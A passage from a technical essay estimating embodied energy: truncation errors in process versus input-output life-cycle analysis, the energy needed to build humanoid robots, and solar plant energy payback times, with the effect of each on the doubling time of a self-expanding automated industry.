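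This example uses an invented economy with two industries. Metal producers burn 20 MJ of fuel per dollar of output, and machinery makers burn 2 MJ. A dollar of metal requires $0.20 of metal and $0.10 of machinery parts, while a dollar of machinery requires $0.30 of metal and $0.10 of machinery parts. The table traces an order for one dollar of machinery.

| Round | Metal ($) | Machinery ($) | Energy (MJ) | Running total (MJ) |
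|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery factory | 0 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Its suppliers | 0.300 | 0.100 | 6.20 | 8.20 |
| Their suppliers | 0.090 | 0.040 | 1.88 | 10.08 |
| Next round | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.63 | 10.71 |
| Next round | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.21 | 10.91 |
| **All rounds** | **0.435** | **1.159** | **11.01** | **11.01** |

In the third row, for example, making the suppliers' $0.30 of metal takes another $0.06 of metal, and making their $0.10 of parts takes $0.03 of metal, for a total of $0.09. The matrix inverse gives the last row directly, with $0.435 of metal at 20 MJ per dollar and $1.159 of machinery at 2 MJ per dollar adding up to 11.01 MJ.

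After the first few rounds, each round adds about a third as much energy as the one before. An analyst who stopped at the factory's immediate suppliers would miss 26% of the total. Counting one more round would cut the error to 8%.

### Errors from prices and averages

Input-output tables record money, so the results depend on prices. If the machinery in the example sells for $5 per kilogram, the estimate is 55 MJ/kg. If its makers doubled their profit margin and the analyst kept the same energy figure per dollar, the estimate would rise although nothing physical had changed.

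Buyers also pay different prices for the same product. Lenzen points out that the formula treats $100 of electricity as the same amount of energy whether an aluminum smelter or a travel agency buys it. Suppose the average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the smelter pays 5 cents. For that $100, the table would show the smelter using 1,000 kilowatt-hours when it used 2,000. Recording energy purchases in joules instead of dollars solves this, and Lenzen did so for fuels, electricity and gas in Australia. Most other industries sell too wide a range of products for physical units to work.

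The table causes a further error by giving one average for everything an industry makes. Australia's shipbuilding industry makes ferries, navy vessels and aluminum dinghies, which probably take quite different amounts of energy per dollar. Lenzen tested the effect by merging product groups at random. Merging two groups usually changed the results by less than 50%, and merging a hundred by less than 100%. The error in real tables should be smaller because statisticians merge similar products.

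Imports add to the uncertainty because many national tables assume that foreign factories use the same energy per dollar as domestic ones. In Lenzen's example, assembling cars in Australia takes about 4 MJ per Australian dollar, while making imported vehicles and parts probably takes about 12 MJ.

Many of these errors are random and partly cancel. Lenzen varied all the entries at random in repeated simulations and found that errors of 20 to 80% in individual entries produced errors of only about 10 to 20% in total energy. Truncation errors can't cancel because they all make the result too low.

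### How much process analysis misses

Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories*, concluded that truncation can cause errors of around 50%. The method was to calculate total energy from the Australian table, cut the calculation off after each round of suppliers and see how much was missing. These are some of the results for primary energy:

| Industry | Factory only | Plus its suppliers | Plus two rounds | Plus three rounds | Error of input-output figure |
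|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and insurance | 100% | 85% | 66% | 47% | 17% |
| Coal mining | 87% | 49% | 33% | 23% | 24% |
| Basic chemicals | 59% | 29% | 16% | 9% | 32% |
| Steel, concrete and refined oil | 55% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 16% |
| Electricity | 17% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 7% |

Two rounds of suppliers involve about 10,000 supply paths, more than most analysts could check by hand. A process analysis that covered them all would be more accurate than input-output analysis for basic chemicals. But for mining, services and the later stages of manufacturing, which presumably include machine building, Lenzen ranks input-output analysis above even a process analysis covering three rounds of suppliers.

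The calculation probably overstates how much a competent analyst would miss. It cuts off every supply path after the same number of rounds, whereas an analyst would follow steel back to the mine and drop stationery at once. It also treats the input-output table as complete and accurate. Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018) reviewed such estimates in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis* and found that most rely on an artificial benchmark of this kind. Modeling choices changed the estimated error significantly, even with the same underlying data. Stricter rules about which inputs analysts may ignore did little to reduce it.

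### When both methods measure the same product

If truncation were the main difference, process figures would usually be lower. Researchers often cite Lenzen and Dey's *Truncation error in embodied energy analyses of basic iron and steel products* (2000) for this expectation. The study traced the energy used to make Australian steel back to each supplying industry.

Steubing, de Koning and colleagues tested the expectation much more widely in *How do carbon footprints from LCA and EEIOA databases compare?* (2022). They matched 4,567 pairs of products from the same regions in ecoinvent and EXIOBASE, a worldwide input-output database. They compared carbon footprints, not energy, and used a version of EXIOBASE that measures goods in kilograms or megajoules, which avoids most of the price problem.

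Only 44% of the pairs agreed within a factor of two. The process figure was at least twice as high in 29% of cases and less than half as high in another 24%. It was higher in 51% of cases, so there was no general sign of truncation. The median process figure was 9% lower for manufactured goods and 43% lower for mining products. Some of the disagreement probably comes from imperfect matches, such as pairing one chemical with the average for hundreds.

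In *Environmental Impact of Machinery and Equipment*, Liu, Jiang and Hertwich compared the emissions per euro of about 390 machinery products in ecoinvent with input-output figures from EXIOBASE and from the national tables of the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. Most of the process figures were higher than the input-output ones, and they had almost no correlation with the figures from the national tables. But about 54% of the ecoinvent prices were sums of input costs that left out wages, profits and overheads. If a machine's true price were twice its listed price, its calculated emissions per euro would be twice the true figure. So this comparison gives little reason to think that process analysis overstates the energy in a kilogram of machinery.

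Averages over broad groups of machinery conceal large differences in emissions. EXIOBASE divides all machinery into seven groups, while the US table divides it into 94. Emissions per euro in these narrower groups range from 0.29 to 3.7 times the average for the EXIOBASE group they belong to.

### The missing machines and buildings

Input-output analysis also has a large gap, because national accountants record a new lathe or factory as an investment, not as an input to the goods it helps make. Ordinary coefficients therefore include the steel that a gear factory buys but leave out its lathes and building. Process databases often include at least some of this equipment, which may be one reason their figures aren't consistently lower than input-output figures. Steubing and colleagues found that ecoinvent, a process database, gave mostly higher footprints than input-output analysis for renewable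 electricity, where building the plant causes much of the emissions.

Lenzen recommends including these investments in *A*. In the two-industry example, suppose making a dollar of either product wears out $0.05 of machinery. Adding this to the machinery inputs raises the energy per dollar of machinery from 11.0 to 12.0 MJ, or 9%. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which the same correction raised countries' carbon footprints by 7 to 48% and the figure for office machinery by up to 60%.

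These corrections usually spread a machine's embodied energy over its working life. A fast-growing industry has to use that energy much earlier, so the right amount to count for factories depends on the growth rate.

### Do hybrid methods give better answers?

A hybrid method uses process data for the main steps and an input-output table for the gaps. If a study of a machine left out $500 of freight, the analyst would add $500 times the freight industry's energy per dollar. When researchers used EXIOBASE to fill gaps throughout ecoinvent, the median carbon footprint rose by 7% and the average by 14%. They filled only the gaps they could find with limited manual work. *Correcting remaining truncations in hybrid life cycle assessment database compilation* (Agez, Muller and colleagues, 2022) deals with the gaps that remained.

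A higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate, as Yang, Heijungs and Brandão (2017) argue in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) does not necessarily yield more accurate results*. They invented an economy that produces corn, wheat, energy, machines and popcorn, so they would know the true emissions. Making a kilogram of popcorn caused 3.55 kg of carbon dioxide emissions. A process analysis that left out corn gave 2.36 kg, about 34% too low. A hybrid analysis that filled the gap with an average for agriculture gave 5.87 kg, 65% too high, because the average included wheat, which caused five times the direct emissions of corn per dollar. When they made wheat much cleaner, the hybrid became more accurate than the process analysis.

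Yang and colleagues also proved that the two basic methods give identical results when they use the same level of detail and each process makes one product. Disagreements in practice must therefore come from the data and its gaps rather than the arithmetic.

Pomponi and Lenzen (2018) replied in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results* that the popcorn economy was too simple. The energy missed by cutting a supply chain short depends on how quickly the contributions from successive rounds of suppliers shrink, which the largest eigenvalue of *A* measures. It is 0.33 in the machinery example above, where each later round adds about a third as much as the one before. The popcorn economy's eigenvalue is only 0.12, compared with 0.39 for Rwanda, 0.71 for the United States and 0.82 for Italy. Contributions shrink much more slowly in real supply chains, so cutting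 them short misses more energy.

They then strengthened the links between the five industries, for instance by having the energy industry run largely on corn. They report that leaving out corn now caused an error of 70.8%, slightly more than the 70.0% from averaging corn with wheat. The totals in their manuscript instead give 73% and 81%, which would reverse the result. Recalculating from their coefficients gives about 66% for leaving out corn and 25% for averaging, so their conclusion seems to hold. Their economy is hardly realistic either. At the prices they use, growing a kilogram of corn that sells for $2 takes $2.50 worth of machinery.

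The eigenvalues of real economies are better evidence than either version of the popcorn economy. They make large gaps plausible, but they don't show that an industry average would fill any particular gap well. Using an average is fairly safe for electricity, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because tables usually list it separately. It would work poorly for an AI processor, since an electronics average might also cover cables and televisions. Finer tables reduce this problem. Pomponi and Lenzen describe an Australian project that expanded 106 industries to 1,284 and separated aluminum from other metals because smelting it takes so much energy.

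In *Uncertainty implications of hybridization in life cycle assessment*, Suh and Perkins filled the gaps in a process study of a jacket one at a time and simulated the uncertainty after each change. They argue that hybrids gain accuracy but lose some precision. The dispute has since shifted to whether researchers should complete the supply chain or model the economy more realistically. Schaubroeck (2019) argues in *Both completing system boundaries and realistic modeling of the economy are of interest* that they don't need to choose between the two.

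### Which inputs belong in a doubling time

A growth calculation must include the energy that an industry has to use before its next generation of plants and machines can run. *A Question of Boundaries* applies this test to oil and counts refining, because the machines that drill the next well run on diesel. A calculation of carbon emissions would need a wider boundary that includes car trips by the people who install solar panels.

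Neither ordinary method matches what an automated industry needs:

| Input | Process analysis | Input-output analysis | Doubling-time calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, fuel and electricity | Included | Included | Include |
| Advertising, insurance and similar services | Mostly left out | Included | Mostly leave out |
| Workers' food, housing and leisure | Left out | Left out | Leave out |
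| Factories and machine tools | Partly included | Left out | Include once |
| Roads to new mines and plants | Partly included | Mostly left out | Include |
| Robots and computing that replace workers | Left out | Left out | Include |

Most published figures never included workers' consumption, so removing it doesn't change them. Ordinary input-output tables treat what households buy as final consumption, not as an input to industry. An automated industry would not need some of the services that raise input-output figures above process figures, such as payroll, but it would still need freight, repairs and some kind of planning.

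Both methods treat human labor as if it took no energy, so the energy used by the robots that replace it has to be added. The energy to run them is probably small. If a tonne of machinery takes 250 hours of work, and a robot working at human speed draws 1 kilowatt for its body and computing, the job uses 900 MJ. That is about 2% of the 50,000 MJ embodied in a tonne of machinery at 50 MJ/kg. At a quarter of human speed, the share would be about 7%. The industry also has to build the robots first, which the growth equation includes separately, along with other machinery.

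If the growth equation already counts factories, each product's embodied energy has to exclude factory wear, as in the machine-tool estimate.

### What an undercount does to the doubling time

If a published figure misses a fraction *u* of the energy needed to build a power plant, then

*true payback time = published payback time ÷ (1 − u)*

Correcting a 50% undercount therefore doubles the payback time. The table below starts from a published payback time of one year and assumes that owners reinvest all output and that plants last much longer than their payback time.

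| Share of energy missed | True payback (years) | Doubling time, no lead time (years) | Doubling time, half-year lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.39 | 1.70 |

With a half-year lead time, correcting a 50% undercount of embodied energy lengthens the estimated doubling time by about 70% instead of 100%, because the lead time doesn't depend on embodied energy.

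For solar panels, an undercount of 50% seems pessimistic. Much of the energy used to make them goes into a few steps that producers measure closely, such as purifying silicon and growing crystals. If filling the gaps in energy data added 7 to 14%, as researchers' additions did to carbon footprints in ecoinvent, a one-year energy payback time would rise to only 1.07 to 1.14 years. But those additions covered only the gaps that were easy to find, so an undercount of 30% is quite possible.

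## Energy needed to build a robot

Neither process analysis nor input-output analysis includes the robots that would replace human workers, so a doubling-time calculation has to add the energy needed to build them. Few studies have measured this energy for any robot. Most cover specialized machines, as does Hoogerbrugge's *Measuring the environmental impact of a livestock feeding robot life cycle*, and there seems to be no published life-cycle study of a humanoid or any other legged robot. An estimate for a humanoid therefore has to start from similar machines and a list of parts.

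### What a robot arm takes

Schneider Electric's *Product Environmental Profile* (2023) reports that manufacturing the Lexium Cobot, a six-jointed arm designed to work beside people, takes 2,640 MJ of primary energy, assuming Chinese electricity. The arm weighs 12 kg without its packaging, so this is 220 MJ/kg, though the energy figure includes a little for the packaging.

The profile's list of materials allows a rough breakdown. The arm contains 5.5 kg of aluminum, which accounts for 960 MJ at Worrell and colleagues' figure of 174 MJ of primary energy per kg. Its five circuit boards weigh 0.4 kg and would take about 450 MJ if they resembled an A100 card. The 5.3 kg of steel would take about 145 MJ if it were ordinary steel, but most of it is stainless. That leaves nearly 1,100 MJ for machining, copper, packaging, and the nickel and chromium in the steel.

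The aluminum, boards and steel account for about 760 MJ of delivered energy. The remaining 1,100 MJ would convert to about 430 MJ of delivered energy if it were all electricity, and would stay at 1,100 MJ if it were all furnace fuel. The arm therefore embodies between 100 and 150 MJ/kg of delivered energy, two to three times as much as a machine made mostly of steel.

These figures cover only one product, and Schneider Electric calculated them with a 2016 database. The material list also doesn't mention magnets, although the motors almost certainly contain some. The "various" category weighs 0.9 kg, but nearly all of that is cotton in the packaging, so the magnets are either counted as steel or missing.

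### Cars and battery packs

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* compares a humanoid's body to a car, since both contain steel, aluminum, copper, plastics and electronics. Suppose an electric car without its battery is 65% steel, 12% aluminum, 15% plastics and rubber, 3% copper and 5% glass and other materials. Based on the same energy figures as for other machines, producing these materials takes about 43 MJ/kg of delivered energy. A manufacturing multiplier of 1.7 brings the total for the car to about 73 MJ/kg.

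The battery needs its own estimate. Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots* gives the capacity of the pack in Tesla's Optimus humanoid as 2.3 kilowatt-hours. At a typical 0.18 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, it would weigh about 13 kg. The following breakdown assumes a nickel-rich lithium-ion pack and uses energy figures that *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* applies to parts of a solar power system:

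| Material | Assumed mass (kg) | MJ/kg | Energy (MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum | 3 | 76 | 228 |
| Nickel | 2 | 135 | 270 |
| Graphite | 2.5 | 35 | 88 |
| Copper | 1.5 | 37 | 56 |
| Everything else, counted as plastic | 4 | 28 | 112 |
| **Total** | **13** | **58** | **754** |

The materials take about 330 MJ per kilowatt-hour of capacity. Battery factories also have to dry the electrodes, keep moisture out of the air and charge each cell for the first time. If that takes 40 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilowatt-hour of capacity, it adds 144 MJ. Rejected cells and lithium refining would add more, so a reasonable middle estimate of delivered energy is 100 MJ/kg, or about 570 MJ per kilowatt-hour. This could easily be off by a factor of two, because battery-grade graphite and lithium compounds need more processing than the table allows for.

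### What is in a humanoid

Humanoids have no standard design yet (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026, *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain*). They can have more than 40 driven axes, compared with at most seven for a conventional industrial robot. Each joint is moved by an actuator, a unit of motor, gears and housing. The research firm IDTechEx analyzed over 50 humanoids and prototypes and found that they typically have 31 actuators, not counting the hands, and that these actuators make up about 56% of the robot's weight (reported in Industry Europe's *Trends and outlook for actuators*). In a 70 kg robot, that is 39 kg of actuators, or about 1.3 kg each.

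According to Nikolic's *The next commodity battleground*, a humanoid robot weighing 50 to 90 kg contains 17 to 25 kg of aluminum, 4 to 8 kg of copper, 1 to 2 kg of rare earths, and 4 to 8 kg of lithium, nickel and cobalt combined. The last figure looks high for a single battery pack, because a nickel-rich battery needs about 1 kg of these three metals per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 4 to 8 kg would be enough for two or three packs the size of the one in Optimus.

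The inventory below fits IDTechEx's share for actuators and Nikolic's ranges for aluminum and copper. All figures are delivered energy for finished parts, and the last column uses the middle values.

| Part | Mass (kg) | Low (MJ/kg) | Middle (MJ/kg) | High (MJ/kg) | Energy, middle (MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum frame and actuator housings | 21 | 95 | 130 | 180 | 2,730 |
| Precision gears and bearings | 12 | 70 | 105 | 215 | 1,260 |
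| Other motor steel | 8 | 30 | 45 | 70 | 360 |
| Magnets | 3 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 750 |
| Copper windings and wiring | 5.5 | 40 | 50 | 75 | 275 |
| Battery | 13 | 60 | 100 | 200 | 1,300 |
| Electronics and sensors | 1.5 | 130 | 350 | 1,800 | 525 |
| Plastics | 6 | 30 | 100 | 120 | 600 |
| **Whole robot** | **70** | **68** | **111** | **212** | **7,800** |

The low total is 4,750 MJ and the high total is 14,850 MJ. For aluminum and ordinary steel parts, the low and high cases use the same waste and process energy as the press brake cases. In the middle case, a third of the metal becomes scrap and processing takes 5 MJ per kg of purchased metal. None of the cases assumes that factories recycle their scrap, so recycling could considerably reduce the energy for aluminum.

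Gears for robot joints must be very accurate, because a small error at the shoulder becomes a larger one at the hand, so factories grind them slowly to their final shape. The low estimate of the energy needed to make them is 70 MJ/kg, the high-waste figure for ordinary steel parts. The middle estimate adds the energy used by a grinding machine that draws 10 kW and finishes 1 kg of gears an hour. In the high estimate, the same machine finishes 0.25 kg an hour.

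The magnets are an alloy of iron, boron and rare earths, mainly neodymium and praseodymium. A humanoid contains 0.92 kg of these two metals, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The robot boom has a magnet problem*. They make up about 30% of the alloy, which implies about 3 kg of magnets. Producing neodymium takes far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum of 6 MJ/kg for extracting it from its oxide, because rare earths are chemically so alike that refiners need hundreds of steps to separate them. The magnet values in the table are guesses, but even at 1,000 MJ/kg, magnets would raise the middle total by less than a third.

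Electronics account for a quarter of the gap between the low and high totals, more than any other item, although they are only 2% of the mass. But the high estimate for electronics, 1,800 MJ/kg, would require every motor drive to be as densely packed with chips as a small AI processor card, which is unlikely. With electronics held at 350 MJ/kg, the high total falls to about 12,700 MJ. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the battery, the aluminum and the gears, in roughly equal parts.

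### How good the comparisons are

The middle estimate of 111 MJ/kg is near the lower end of the range for the robot arm, which somewhat supports it, but the two estimates share several inputs. The arm is a good guide to a humanoid's joints because it has 2 kg of robot per joint, close to the 2.3 kg of a 70 kg humanoid with 31 actuators. However, the arm has no battery, and its designers can use more steel because it does not have to carry its own weight around.

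A car is a better guide to mass production. Carmakers have had a century to reduce waste, and they buy parts in larger volumes than any robot maker has. But much of a car is pressed sheet steel, plastic and glass, and it has only a few large motors. Using the car's 73 MJ/kg for a humanoid would leave out most of the energy needed for small precise gears and powerful magnets.

Energy per kilogram may not be a good measure for such different machines. Arias-Castillo and Viere found that mass was more strongly associated with manufacturing emissions than lifetime or hours of use were. That supports scaling by mass, but they compared rankings, so their result means only that heavier machines usually cause more emissions. Emissions per kilogram could still vary a lot. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* illustrates the same caution by contrasting a steel robot arm with a carbon-fiber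 drone.

Better data may take a while. IEEE RAS's *How Green Is Your Robot?* describes a toolkit that combines ratings for carbon footprint, energy efficiency and other qualities into a score from 0 to 100. Its developers have not decided how much weight to give each rating, and even if they had, the score could not replace a figure in megajoules.

Truncation error and spare batteries both favor a figure somewhat above 111 MJ/kg. If the inventory misses 30% of the energy through truncation, the true figure is 159 MJ/kg. Adamas Intelligence expects Optimus to run for about eight hours on a charge, so its owner might keep three packs for round-the-clock work. The two extra packs would raise the total to 10,400 MJ, or 149 MJ per kg of robot, though a robot that repeats the same task in one place could run from a cable instead. A sensible working figure is therefore 150 MJ/kg, which puts a 70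 kg robot at 10.5 GJ.

### Building energy and running energy

A robot that draws 1 kilowatt, the value in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, uses as much energy as it embodies, 10.5 GJ, in about 120 days. Both amounts are delivered energy. If the 150 MJ/kg were primary energy, the robot's electricity use would have to be converted to primary energy too. At 2.5 units of primary energy per unit of electricity, the robot would use as much as it embodies in 49 days.

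One kilowatt is probably an overestimate for the body alone. Optimus draws about 500 watts during intensive work, and a 2.3 kilowatt-hour pack that lasts eight hours implies an average of about 290 watts. At that rate, the robot would take 14 months to use as much energy as it took to build. If it also uses a thirtieth of a data center server, adding 400 watts, the time falls to about six months.

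The robot arm gives a similar result. Manufacturing it took 2,640 MJ of primary energy. It draws 150 watts for 60% of the time, and over ten years on European electricity it uses 77,100 MJ of primary energy, 29 times as much as its manufacture. It takes about 125 days to use as much energy as its manufacture did.

Carbon footprint studies also find that operation causes most emissions, although its share depends on working hours and the local grid. Operation causes 95% of the arm's lifetime emissions. ABB, a large manufacturer, found in internal studies that the share is more than 70% for the robots it sells, according to IFR's *ABB Robotics leads global effort to standardize measurement*. These lifetime ratios are a poor guide to a fast-growing industry, however. If its fleet doubles every year, the average robot is less than 18 months old, so building accounts for a much larger share of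 the energy used so far than over a full lifetime.

Training the robots' software also takes energy. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* reports that training one model that turns camera images and instructions into movements took about 6.4 megawatt-hours (23 GJ), not counting the language model it was based on. That is as much energy as building two robots. But a model is trained only once and can then be copied to any number of robots, so training would hardly affect the energy per robot unless models became vastly larger.

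### Why robots add little to the total

Robots mostly move, join and inspect things, which takes far less energy than making the materials. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that putting up a transmission tower takes 24 hours of robot work per tonne. A robot drawing 1 kilowatt would use 0.086 MJ/kg for this, about 0.3% of the 25 MJ/kg it takes to make the steel.

Industrial plants embody much more energy than the robots that tend them. Binder designs a lightweight aluminum smelting cell that would embody 2,630 GJ, the same as 250 robots. Even with ten robots per cell, the robots would embody only 4% as much energy as the cells.

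The growth equation shows what this means for the doubling time. In its earlier form, *λ = 1/(τ + e/p)*, all of the industry's power goes through one kind of machine. If robots use only a share *s* of the power, they add *s* times their own e/p:

*λ = 1/(τ + s × e/p)*

Here e/p is 120 days, the time a robot takes to use as much energy as it embodies. In the earlier example of 250 hours of robot work per tonne of machinery, robots used about 2% of the energy. Building them adds 2.4 days to a one-year payback time, which lengthens the doubling time by less than 1%. If the robots worked at a quarter of human speed and used 7% of the energy, building them would add about 8 days.

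A simpler calculation also suggests that building robots would take a small share of the world's energy. A billion humanoids at 10.5 GJ each would embody 10.5 exajoules of delivered energy. Doubling this to convert it roughly into primary energy gives less than 4% of the world's energy supply in 2025. Running the robots at 1 kilowatt each would take one terawatt. If they worked day and night, they would put in as many hours as more than four billion full-time workers.

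Binder's economic model is consistent with this. In its fastest-growing version of the US economy, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4% of output by value, compared with 17.1% for machinery and 19.5% for construction.

To lengthen the doubling time by 10%, robots would have to add 36 days to the one-year payback time. If robots used 2% of the industry's power, that would take an embodied energy of about 2,250 MJ/kg, 15 times the working figure of 150 MJ/kg. At 150 MJ/kg, they would have to use 30% of the power.

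Prices give some reason to take a high figure seriously. Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid would cost $30,000, about the price of a car. A 1,500 kg car at 73 MJ/kg embodies 110 GJ. If the robot took as much energy per dollar to build as the car, it would embody nearly 1,600 MJ/kg. At that figure, building robots would lengthen the doubling time by about 7% if the robots used 2% of the power, and by about a quarter if they used 7%.

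The estimate based on energy per dollar is probably much too high, since a robot's price covers more design work and skilled labor per kilogram than a car's. Binder's energy figures fall between the two estimates. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, the fleet that installs the solar power system uses as much energy in 242 days as was needed to build it. At 1 kilowatt per machine, that is 21 GJ each, twice the 10.5 GJ estimated here, perhaps because some of the machines are heavier than a humanoid.

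The energy needed to build robots would matter more if power plants generated the energy used to build them much faster. The 2.4 days that robots add to a one-year energy payback time would be 8% of a 30-day one, even if robots took no more energy to build.

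## How long today's power plants take to repay their energy

Published energy payback times for recent solar plants range from about five months to nearly a year and a half. Much of the difference comes from where the plant is built.

*Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) covers a 3-kilowatt rooftop system in Europe that yields 976 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt of panels, rated by their output in full sun. *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (Smith, Sekar and colleagues, 2024) covers a 100-megawatt plant in Kansas whose panels turn to follow the sun. The plant yields 1,700 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt in its first year, enough to explain its much shorter payback time. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports Fraunhofer ISE's results for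 one Chinese-made panel in different countries.

| System | Site | Assumed life (years) | Payback, primary energy (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooftop, single-crystal silicon (Stucki and colleagues) | Europe | 30 | 1.0 |
| Rooftop, cadmium telluride film (Stucki and colleagues) | Europe | 30 | 0.8 |
| Large plant, silicon (Smith and colleagues) | Phoenix | 30 | 0.5 |
| Large plant, silicon (Smith and colleagues) | Kansas | 30 | 0.6 |
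| Large plant, silicon (Smith and colleagues) | Seattle | 30 | 1.2 |
| Rooftop, silicon (pv magazine) | India | – | 0.44 |
| Rooftop, silicon (pv magazine) | Canada | – | 1.42 |

Seattle gets less sunshine than Phoenix, and the Seattle case also assumes that the panels come from regions with dirtier electricity and end up in a landfill. The studies by Stucki and Smith and their colleagues cover manufacture, transport, installation and disposal, but leave out storage and most of the grid.

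### Where the energy goes

Smith and colleagues list the primary energy for each part of the Kansas plant. The last column below is a rough conversion to delivered energy. It counts the energy for everything from silicon to finished cells as electricity, converted at the 32.3% grid efficiency they use for Kansas. It counts the aluminum frames at 80 MJ/kg and the energy for everything else as fuel.

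| Part (MJ per kilowatt of panels) | Primary | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz and raw silicon | 680 | 220 |
| Polysilicon | 2,700 | 870 |
| Crystals and wafers | 1,340 | 430 |
| Cells | 800 | 260 |
| Panel assembly, with glass, frame and plastics | 3,300 | 2,380 |
| Steel tracker | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Inverter and transformer | 780 | 780 |
| Cables and fence | 380 | 380 |
| Installation | 180 | 180 |
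| **Total** | **11,860** | **7,200** |

The silicon figures in the last column are slightly low, because arc furnaces consume carbon and polysilicon plants use some heat. The figures for the tracker and electrical equipment are probably too high, because factories use some electricity to make these parts.

Smith and colleagues do not separate glass from frames, but their recycling data imply about 37 kg of glass and 10 kg of aluminum per kilowatt. The aluminum takes about 1,700 MJ of primary energy at Worrell and colleagues' figure of 174 MJ/kg, which is half of the total for panel assembly. The glass takes perhaps 550 MJ. Smith and colleagues also mention a panel with glass on both sides that has a lower carbon footprint only because it has no frame.

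Silicon and cells make up nearly half of the total in primary energy but a quarter in delivered energy, where the glass, metal and plastic around them matter more. An industry that runs on its own electricity would therefore gain less from better silicon refining than the published figures imply.

### One plant in primary and delivered energy

The Kansas plant generates 6,120 MJ of electricity per kilowatt in its first year. At a grid efficiency of 32.3%, this replaces about 18,950 MJ of primary energy. Dividing the plant's embodied energy of 11,860 MJ per kilowatt by 18,950 MJ gives a payback time of 0.63 years, or seven and a half months.

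This is slightly longer than Smith and colleagues' own result because they subtract 1,000 MJ for materials that recyclers will recover after 30 years, which is far too late to help a fast-growing industry. They also include 340 MJ for maintenance, but that is only about 11 MJ a year and makes almost no difference.

Counting delivered energy on both sides gives a payback time of 7,200 ÷ 6,120, or 1.18 years. This change in accounting alone adds about seven months. With full reinvestment and no lead time, the doubling time rises from 5 months to nearly 10. The same plant would have a delivered payback time of just under a year in Phoenix and 1.6 years in Seattle.

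Some authors divide a plant's embodied primary energy by its annual electricity output without converting one into the other. For the Kansas plant this gives 1.9 years, which is too long because it includes heat wasted at coal plants, and the industry would not use coal plants. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) calculates lifetime energy returns this way for Central Europe. For each kilowatt of capacity at large plants, it gives 2.0 to 2.2 megawatt-hours of embodied primary energy and an annual yield of 1.1 to 1.2 megawatt-hours, which imply a payback time of 1.7 to 2.0 years. The payback time would be longer with Smith and colleagues' wider boundary, since Beck counts only about two-thirds as much embodied energy as they do.

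### Why solar payback times have fallen

In 1999, the US laboratory then called NREL put payback at four years for rooftop systems with multicrystalline silicon panels and three years for those with thin films. It expected future panels to take two years and one year, respectively (NLR 1999). Both types now repay their energy sooner than it expected. Stucki and colleagues give 1.2 years for multicrystalline panels, which have almost disappeared from the market, and 0.8 years for cadmium telluride, a thin film.

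Much of the improvement comes from using less silicon. Wafers are now about 160 micrometers thick, and sawing turns another 57 micrometers into dust, so about a quarter of the crystal is still lost. Manufacturers used 2.54 kg of polysilicon per kilowatt of panels in 2022. Higher efficiency also helps, because it reduces the glass, framing and tracking equipment needed per kilowatt. According to Philipps and Warmuth, the efficiency of commercial silicon panels rose from about 17% to just under 25% in ten years.

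Energy payback times for solar panels were still falling recently. Frischknecht (2022), in *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems*, gave a payback time of 1.2 years for single-crystal panels using 2021 data, and the update by Stucki and colleagues two years later gave 1.0. Stucki and colleagues attribute the improvement in environmental impacts to higher efficiency, less silicon lost in sawing, and lower energy use in making crystals, wafers, cells and panels. Asia's growing share of production partly offset these gains.

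Newer estimates of the materials and energy in the rest of the plant are also lower. The tracker in Smith and colleagues' inventory contains half as much steel and aluminum as one in a 2013 study. They also inventoried the parts of a new 2.7-megawatt inverter and found that it embodies about half as much energy, for its size, as the 500-kilowatt model in the standard database. Part of the apparent progress may be a correction of old estimates rather than a change in the equipment.

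These panels, at 20.3% efficiency, are already somewhat out of date. Using panels of nearly 25% efficiency, and 2.54 kg of polysilicon at the 2025 Chinese average of 199 MJ/kg, would cut the delivered energy needed to build the plant to roughly 5,900 MJ per kilowatt. The payback time in Kansas would then be a little under a year.

Cadmium telluride panels replace silicon with a thin film that manufacturers deposit directly on glass. Making the whole panel takes 19 to 23 kilowatt-hours of electricity per square meter. Stucki and colleagues' figures for single-crystal silicon add up to about 60 kilowatt-hours per square meter, including heat for polysilicon.

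### Adding batteries and the grid

A factory that operates around the clock cannot run on a solar plant alone. For large plants, Beck estimates that the grid connection takes 0.20 to 0.30 megawatt-hours of primary energy per kilowatt, and that reinforcing the wider grid takes another 0.25 to 0.40. If half of this energy is fuel for generating electricity, the two together take about 1,400 MJ of delivered energy per kilowatt.

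The Kansas plant generates an average of 4.7 kilowatt-hours a day per kilowatt of panels. Spreading this evenly over day and night would mean storing somewhat more than half of it, so 3 kilowatt-hours of batteries per kilowatt of panels is a reasonable allowance. The estimate for a humanoid's battery was 570 MJ of delivered energy per kilowatt-hour of capacity. Beck uses 0.3 to 0.7 megawatt-hours of primary energy for the same capacity, and the upper end of that range is about 1,670 MJ of delivered energy if half of the primary energy goes into generating electricity. Batteries also lose about a tenth of the electricity they store.

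| Kansas system | Embodied energy (MJ/kW, delivered) | Yearly output (MJ/kW) | Payback (years) | Doubling time, no lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
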